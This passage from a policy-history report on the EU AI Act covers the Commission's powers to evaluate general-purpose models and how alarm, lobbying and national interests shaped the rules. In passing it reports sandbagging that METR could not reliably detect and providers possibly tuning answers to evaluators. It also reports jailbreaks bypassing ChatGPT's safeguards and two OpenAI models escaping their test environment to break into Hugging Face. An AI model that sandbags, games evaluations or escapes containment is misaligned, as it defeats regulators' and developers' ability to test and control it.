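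Test results can also stop a release under the Code. Each company defines levels of risk, based at least partly on a model's capabilities, and decides for itself which levels are acceptable. It may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and it must explain its assessment in a report to the AI Office. The Code therefore gives test results more force than Article 55 does.

### The Commission's power to test models

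The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented the whole Code as acting in good faith during that first year. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

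EU lawmakers amended the Act in the summer of 2026 and postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

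Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check whether a provider is complying if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of the most advanced models, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, it can ask the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

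In the November 2023 draft, this was a power to conduct "ex-post evaluations", meaning evaluations after the fact. The adopted version, Article 92, omits "ex-post". Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The article does not say so explicitly, but the omission allows that reading.

The November draft let the authorities demand safeguards, or restrict or withdraw a model, if an evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Article 93 of the adopted Act gives the Commission similar powers. Triggering these powers is the strongest legal effect a test result can have under the Act, and it depends on what a model does rather than how much computation went into it.

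Detailed rules followed in July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training has set
- the source code
- the servers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state during a conversation
- any access that the provider gives its own employees

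The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, because the company could otherwise find out which questions they asked and adjust the model's answers. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

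Evaluators hired by AI companies often get much less access. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its method could not reliably detect sandbagging and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk welcomed the Commission's broader powers for this reason, but wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions of a model without safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions. The Commission could probably obtain one if the provider's employees use it, and if it had the weights, it could remove many safeguards itself.

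Uuk also criticised the rules on experts' independence in the Commission's March 2026 draft. Under the draft, the Commission would consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over the previous 12 months, while the European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years. The draft did not cover research funding or free computing power, or require experts to declare conflicts of interest. Uuk acknowledged that few people were qualified to do this work, and proposed letting evaluators come straight from industry until August 2028.

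The Commission accepted some of this criticism. The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss them if serious doubts arise. The regulation still doesn't set a minimum length for tests or require the Commission to publish a summary of the results, both of which Uuk had requested.

The AI Office's capacity is another limit. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, Parliament's former co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its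 powers more actively.

By early December 2026, no designation of a model below the threshold and no decision on a rebuttal had become public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation would be hard to keep secret for long. A successful rebuttal would be easier to miss, because the model would not be on the list.

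## Public alarm, lobbying and national interests as rival explanations

Lawmakers in 2023 were responding to more than test results. ChatGPT had millions of users and was already causing ordinary problems, well-known scientists were warning of extinction, AI companies were lobbying, and France, Germany and Italy wanted to protect their own start-ups. ChatGPT's popularity and the scientists' warnings help explain why the Act has rules for general-purpose models. Lobbying and national interests better explain why those rules are weaker than the Spanish presidency's first plan. None of these pressures explains the 10^25 FLOP threshold well.

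### Warnings of extinction

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They also wanted new regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power.

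Published tests of GPT-4 played a small part in this alarm. The signatories cited OpenAI's technical report and a study by Microsoft researchers to support their claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They did not cite what testers had found about weapons or self-replication, which was also in OpenAI's report.

The letter's timing fits Parliament's decision to write rules for foundation models. Leading MEPs promised those rules on 17 April, less than four weeks after the letter, and said they shared some of the signatories' concerns. Parliament also wanted the AI Office to keep track of large training runs, which is close to what the signatories had asked for. But Article 28b applied to foundation models regardless of how capable they were, while the signatories wanted to pause only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4.

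The Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Parliament's committees had approved Article 28b 19 days earlier, so the statement came too late to shape it.

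In an interview for *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023), co-rapporteur Brando Benifei also said the law was about everyday life, "not apocalyptic scenarios". He accepted that the risks Altman described existed but did not want people to "over-debate" them.

Alarm better explains the stricter tier, which the Commission seems to have brought into the talks. On 13 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech. At the trilogue that began on 2 October, the Commission suggested extra duties for models with a significant impact. The presidency then wrote of capabilities that nobody yet fully understood, which sounds more like the open letters than like MEPs' complaints about copyright. However, Bruegel and Kai Zenner had proposed a stricter tier before the speech, mainly to spare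 smaller companies.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's original drafting team, has since blamed alarm for the quality of the rules. In a September 2025 interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he recalled "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT appeared. He also told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that some policymakers had focused too much on "extreme, hypothetical risks".

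Mazzini worked at the Commission until July 2024, so he was well placed to see this. But he was speaking in hindsight, and by 2025 he wanted the EU to stop the law or change it substantially, which gave him a reason to present it as a product of panic. TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act*, a profile of Mazzini from a Taiwanese magazine, links the pause letter and President Biden's executive order directly to the concept of systemic risk, but it does not attribute that connection to Mazzini.

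Public alarm may have affected the Act most clearly through international agreements. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2023) observed in November that policymakers worldwide had turned to codes of conduct and were focusing almost exclusively on "safety", at the expense of fundamental rights. The Act's list of systemic risks fits this description, because its drafters took the risks of weapons, hacking and self-replication from the G7's code of conduct.

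The experts' letters of November came too late to have prompted the stricter tier. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes one, sent on 28 November, in which AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the law would be "a historic failure". The Commission had circulated its compromise, which included a stricter tier, nine days earlier.

The letters could still have helped to restore compulsory adversarial testing, which was missing from the presidency's draft of 28 November but had returned by 6 December. However, Parliament's demand for testing is better documented. Agence Europe reported that on 27 November MEPs had asked for binding rules on evaluating and testing models with systemic risk, while the presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. On 6 December, just before the final trilogue, Benifei still listed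 safety checks for the most powerful models among the main disagreements with the Council, according to Eunews (2023).

### ChatGPT's popularity and familiar harms

Mazzini told the Taiwanese magazine that the chapter on general-purpose AI models would never have existed without ChatGPT. He was also speaking in hindsight, but co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache had similarly credited "a powerful chatbot" in June 2023 with showing politicians what was coming.

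Risto Uuk, who worked on these provisions for the Future of Life Institute, gives ChatGPT less credit. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the institute and others pointed out the gap for general-purpose AI in a public consultation in August 2021. He thinks ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore".

The drafts partly support both accounts. The Council had agreed Article 4b before ChatGPT's release, so the EU would probably have had some rules for general-purpose AI anyway. But even without tests of GPT-4, ChatGPT's popularity could explain why Parliament wrote separate duties for models in 2023.

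Familiar harms also explain several of the duties. Copyright is the clearest case, because artists and publishers could object to their work being used as training data without knowing whether a model was dangerous. The final law requires every provider to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

Zenner, who advised the MEP Axel Voss, described how negotiators handled copyright in a 2024 interview with Sickinghe, in *AI Act in progress*. They discussed at length whether to change the Copyright Directive or write a new law, but instead added provisions to the AI Act, which they had no time to discuss in depth. Zenner said they also failed to agree on a method for labelling AI-generated content, so the Act states a general principle and leaves the details for later.

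Other duties arose because companies build on one another's models. Gstrein and colleagues, citing Zenner, explain that Parliament wanted to address problems such as language bias early in development, regardless of how anyone later used the model.

Privacy had less effect on the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 under existing EU privacy law, and the chapter's basic duties for model providers include nothing new on personal data.

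Popularity and familiar harms cannot explain why the stricter tier probably included GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT and could also produce false statements, biased text and propaganda. Ho Chih-hsing, a law researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, asks in the profile of Mazzini what justifies treating the two models differently. In December, drafters removed the automatic trigger for models with many business users, which they would have kept if they had based the tier on popularity.

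### Lobbying by AI companies

OpenAI began lobbying on the Act well before GPT-4. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed its efforts from Commission records in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In June 2022, three employees told Commission officials they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, arguing that GPT-3 "by itself" was not high-risk and describing the company's safeguards.

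On 31 March 2023, 17 days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. It told officials that developers could instruct the model to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. This meeting is the most direct known way that OpenAI's safety work reached the Commission during the negotiations. But OpenAI was showing that its safeguards worked, and Perrigo notes that users could bypass them with jailbreaks.

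OpenAI also demonstrated ChatGPT to MEPs. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory for *Byte by byte* (2023) that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT's capabilities at a meeting, assured her that it was doing all it could for safety, and asked for "flexibility". The observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, describes such presentations as a regular part of OpenAI's lobbying. Some lawmakers may therefore have learned what these models could do from OpenAI's demonstrations rather than its system card.

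The best evidence for OpenAI's influence is a change in Parliament's position. By March 2023, the co-rapporteurs were proposing to classify systems that could write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month in the observatory's data, and four were with OpenAI. In April, the political groups agreed on separate requirements instead. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the new category of foundation models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights.

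OpenAI's lobbying was only one possible cause. Voss had objected that the co-rapporteurs' plan would make many harmless activities high-risk, and they wanted support from his centre-right group. The Commission's 2021 proposal had also focused on regulating uses of AI, so OpenAI was defending a principle that many lawmakers already accepted. OpenAI's 2022 campaign had not stopped the Council from agreeing on Article 4b.

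Companies had mixed success with their requests:

| What the company wanted | When it asked | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | June and September 2022 | The Council kept adapted high-risk rules in November 2022; Parliament chose separate duties in June 2023 |
| Google and Microsoft: no duty to disclose copyrighted training material | During the 2023 trilogues | Negotiators kept a duty to summarise training content |
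| Microsoft: no references to independent experts | During the 2023 trilogues | The presidency proposed compulsory outside testing in October and dropped it in November |
| Microsoft: rules only for the most capable models | 13 October 2023 | Negotiators kept basic duties for all models |
| Google: no special tier for advanced models | October 2023 | Negotiators kept the tier |

The observatory argues that Microsoft must have had inside information because it responded to the tiered approach four days before the press reported it. But the French news service Contexte had apparently reported the Commission's idea by early October, so Microsoft could have learned of it there. Either way, Microsoft's paper came after the Commission suggested the approach, so the paper cannot have been the source of the idea.

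Lobbying more convincingly explains the loss of compulsory outside testing. The US government supported a similar position in August 2023, suggesting that experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent. Yet the presidency proposed outside testers in October and dropped them only after France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules. This suggests that the companies needed help from governments.

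The observatory also found that senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023 by the time of its study. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, and one was with academics and research institutes. These figures show who had access to officials, but not which arguments changed the law.

### France, Germany, Italy and their start-ups

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They also wanted developers to publish model cards, according to National Technology News' *France, Germany and Italy agree on foundations for AI regulation*.

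France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that hoped to compete with the leading US companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes their close ties to their governments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser and lobbyist for Mistral and helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies criticised Parliament's rules. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models, and the French, German and Italian governments took the same position in November.

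Microsoft and OpenAI had made much the same argument. It probably carried more weight coming from Mistral and Aleph Alpha because the governments saw these two companies as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on US companies. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Green MEPs then asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing made the question reasonable, but it does not prove that the companies had coordinated.

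National pressure best explains the role of codes of practice in the final law. The Commission added codes and model cards to its compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper circulated and after more than a week of open opposition from the three governments. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) judged that this compromise kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The governments had also asked that no sanctions apply at first, and under the final law companies could not be fined until a year after their duties began. That delay may be a concession to them, but the only evidence is its similarity to their request.

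The exemption of most open-source models from the documentation duties also fits, since it was not in Parliament's text and it helped Mistral, which had released its first model openly. But Open Future and other supporters of open-source AI had wanted lighter rules for their own reasons.

National interests are a weaker explanation for the compute threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory says that only GPT-4 met the threshold when the law was agreed, so European companies escaped the stricter duties. But the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 after the three governments intervened. Negotiators who mainly wanted to protect European companies would have had good reason to keep the higher number.

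Mistral's public model in November 2023, which had about 7 billion parameters, was also far below either threshold. By the rule C = 6ND, training a model of that size with 10^25 FLOP would take about 240 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times as many as GPT-4 reportedly used. Even Philipp Hacker's proposed threshold of 10^24 would have required 24 trillion. A threshold could therefore exempt only the larger models that Mistral planned to build, and 10^25 did not exempt them for long. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral passed it with Large 2 in July 2024, more than a year before the rules began to apply.

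Removing the automatic trigger for models with 10,000 business users would have been more useful to a European start-up, because even a modest model could have reached that number by selling well. No public document gives this as the reason for the removal.

The three governments did not get what they had asked for. Mangin compared the deal with their paper and concluded in December that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", since the stricter tier kept binding duties. The observatory saw a victory for industry because it compared the deal with Parliament's June position, and most of the obligations proposed there were gone.

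The start-ups were satisfied with the final Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said it was "fine" after late improvements.

### The deadline and later recollections

Participants have since said that the wish to finish quickly was another pressure. Zenner said in a 2025 interview for GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law". In the Neue Zürcher Zeitung interview, Mazzini recalled that "everyone was keen to pass a law fast" before the terms of Parliament and the Commission ended in 2024.

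The deadline helps explain why negotiators used a computation threshold and left so much detail to later codes and guidelines. It probably also made the three governments more willing to compromise, because without a deal they risked having no AI Act before the European elections in June. But the deadline cannot explain why negotiators chose 10^25 over 10^26, since a rule with either number could be drafted equally quickly.

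The later accounts differ partly because the speakers want different things. Mazzini, who remembers alarm and haste, wants to undo much of the law. Benifei and Spain's Carme Artigas stressed fundamental rights and democracy in their March 2025 letter about the Code of Practice. Benifei's account of Parliament's aims is easier to trust because he gave Vanham and Gordon similar reasons in July 2023, before negotiators agreed on the stricter tier.
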